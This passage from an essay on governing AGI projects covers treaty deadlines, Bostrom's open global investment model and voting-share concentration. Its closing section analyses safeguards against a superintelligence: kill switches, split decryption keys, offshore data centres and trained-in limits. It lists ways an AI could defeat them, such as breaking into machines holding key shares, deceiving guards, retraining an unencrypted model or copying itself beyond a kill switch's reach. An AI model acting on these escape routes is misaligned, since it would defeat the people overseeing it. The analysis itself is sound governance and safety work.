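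Intelsat's deadline worked because its members still needed one another when it arrived. Members of an AGI project might not need one another after AGI. If an intelligence explosion began within a year of AGI, the United States could have a decisive strategic advantage for up to four years before it had to renegotiate. A deadline before AGI would give the allies much more leverage, since the project would still need their chips and researchers, but it would be hard to set because nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Under the draft treaty, a committee of experts would decide if necessary whether AGI existed, and a government that benefited from the temporary arrangement would want the committee to decide that it did not.

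The consequences of missing the deadline matter at least as much as the date. If the old rules continue until members agree on new ones, the country that benefits from them can stall. If the agency's authority lapses, it still has the weights and the computers, and no one has a clear right to control them. A better default would automatically transfer something valuable, for instance by reducing the American share of the vote to 40 percent on a fixed date. The treaty's drafters would have to secure this at the beginning, while the United States still wanted something in return.

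Forethought's series also includes a proposal for the United States to halt frontier AI development for one month when AI crosses certain thresholds, and to invite other countries to draft treaties on the problems of an intelligence explosion. A month is very little time to negotiate treaties. Intelsat's founders needed two years to agree on the temporary rules for a satellite company, and their successors took four more to replace them. Governments could move much faster if they had drafted the treaties in advance, but they would still have to agree on what each would give up.

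### Letting the world buy shares

Bostrom prefers to avoid a government agency. Under his "open global investment" model, one or more ordinary companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments worldwide could buy their shares. The host government would still regulate the companies and could stop them from training or selling a dangerous model. It would also promise not to nationalise them or force foreign shareholders to sell. To make that promise more believable, a company could put some data centres and model weights abroad, and perhaps install the kill switch that needs messages from several countries.

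The model has two main protections against domination. The company and the government would each have substantial power over the other, and powerful people in many countries would own shares that would lose value if a government seized the company. Bostrom argues that property law is older and better tested than any institution governments might invent for AGI. A secret national project would have neither protection. He notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman learned about it only after he became president.

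Bostrom also argues that the model is fairer than it looks. An American national project would leave out 95.8 percent of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for world stock ownership, while it would be 0.96 for a national project in which every American had an equal stake and no foreigner had any. Both figures describe extreme inequality, and the comparison covers only ownership shares. A poor country could still gain more from a treaty that guaranteed it a portion of the profits.

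Wide ownership is also different from wide control. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote, some ten and some a thousand, and the founders and other key parties receive the shares with the most votes. If 1 percent of the shares had a thousand votes each and the rest had one, the owners of that 1 percent would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only an example, and he would ideally spread both profits and votes widely. But the founders of today's AI companies have a strong interest in a share structure that keeps them in charge.

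In one variant, the government suppresses or merges the company's competitors, which would produce a building agency owned by shareholders. In the other, several companies compete, which is close to the present situation. Bostrom is neutral between the two. In a preface to the paper, he describes the model as basically the status quo, though an imperfect version of it, and says he offers it for comparison, not because he is highly confident in it.

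*Open Global Investment comparisons and criticisms* sorts the objections to the model into three groups: it won't work, it won't do enough even if it works, and it will have bad side effects. Bostrom's general answer is that people should compare the model with other proposals that governments might accept. This is a fair answer to those who prefer an ideal world agency, but it is less persuasive against the worry that the government would break its promises. The Pentagon put Anthropic under severe pressure without confiscating anything, though the partial protection the company got from the courts supports Bostrom's faith in established law.

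He intends the model for the period before full superintelligence. He hopes that by then people will understand the situation better and have very capable AI to advise them on what should come next.

### Safeguards against a superintelligence

All these designs become less reliable once the agency, or a government that has captured it, controls a superintelligence. Forethought leaves open whether members could enforce their agreement against a member that had gained a decisive strategic advantage. The table gives a rough estimate of how reliable each safeguard would be, assuming that the AI obeys the leader who is trying to take over.

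| Safeguard | What has to be true for it to work | Does it depend on the leader's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Voting rules, boards, property rights and deadlines | Somebody can enforce them | Yes, unless outsiders have comparable power |
| Kill switches | The leader can't bypass them or run the model elsewhere | Not at first, but probably later |
| A split decryption key | Enough founders protect their shares, and the model isn't running | No for stored copies, yes for a running one |
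| Data centres abroad | The allies can run a model that is about as capable | No, while theirs keeps up |
| Limits trained into the AI | Outsiders checked the training, and nobody can retrain the AI secretly | No, until the leader can replace the AI |

The mathematics of secret sharing is the only part of the design that no intelligence can defeat, because five points on a curve of degree five are consistent with every possible secret. A superintelligence could get around it by breaking into the computers where the founders kept their shares, deceiving the officials who guarded them, or training a new model that nobody had encrypted. A kill switch can also be bypassed. It works only if members use it before the leader has copied the AI outside the data centres the switch controls, so members need clear warning signs and need to decide in advance how to respond to them.

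Control over what the AI is trained to do may matter more than control over how people later use it. MacAskill treats constraints on the model specification as a major decision and would forbid the AI to be loyal to any single country or person. A system that really lacked such loyalty would refuse some illegitimate orders even after its leader had stopped listening to the other members. Those members would therefore need to watch the training, since a vote on the specification alone would give them little protection.

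In 1946 the consultants chose the protection that depends least on anyone's goodwill, a balance in which every major party has what the others have. For AI, several members would each run an equally capable model on their own territory, with enough chips to keep up with one another. They would then deter one another, as states might also do without a common agency. The agency would give up much of its monopoly, and thieves would have several places to steal the weights from.

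A balance of this kind protects people from a human ruler but much less from the AI. If every member ran copies of the same model, any hidden flaw in it would affect them all. The members could avoid this by developing different models. But each would then want the best one, and the race the agency was supposed to end could start again among them.
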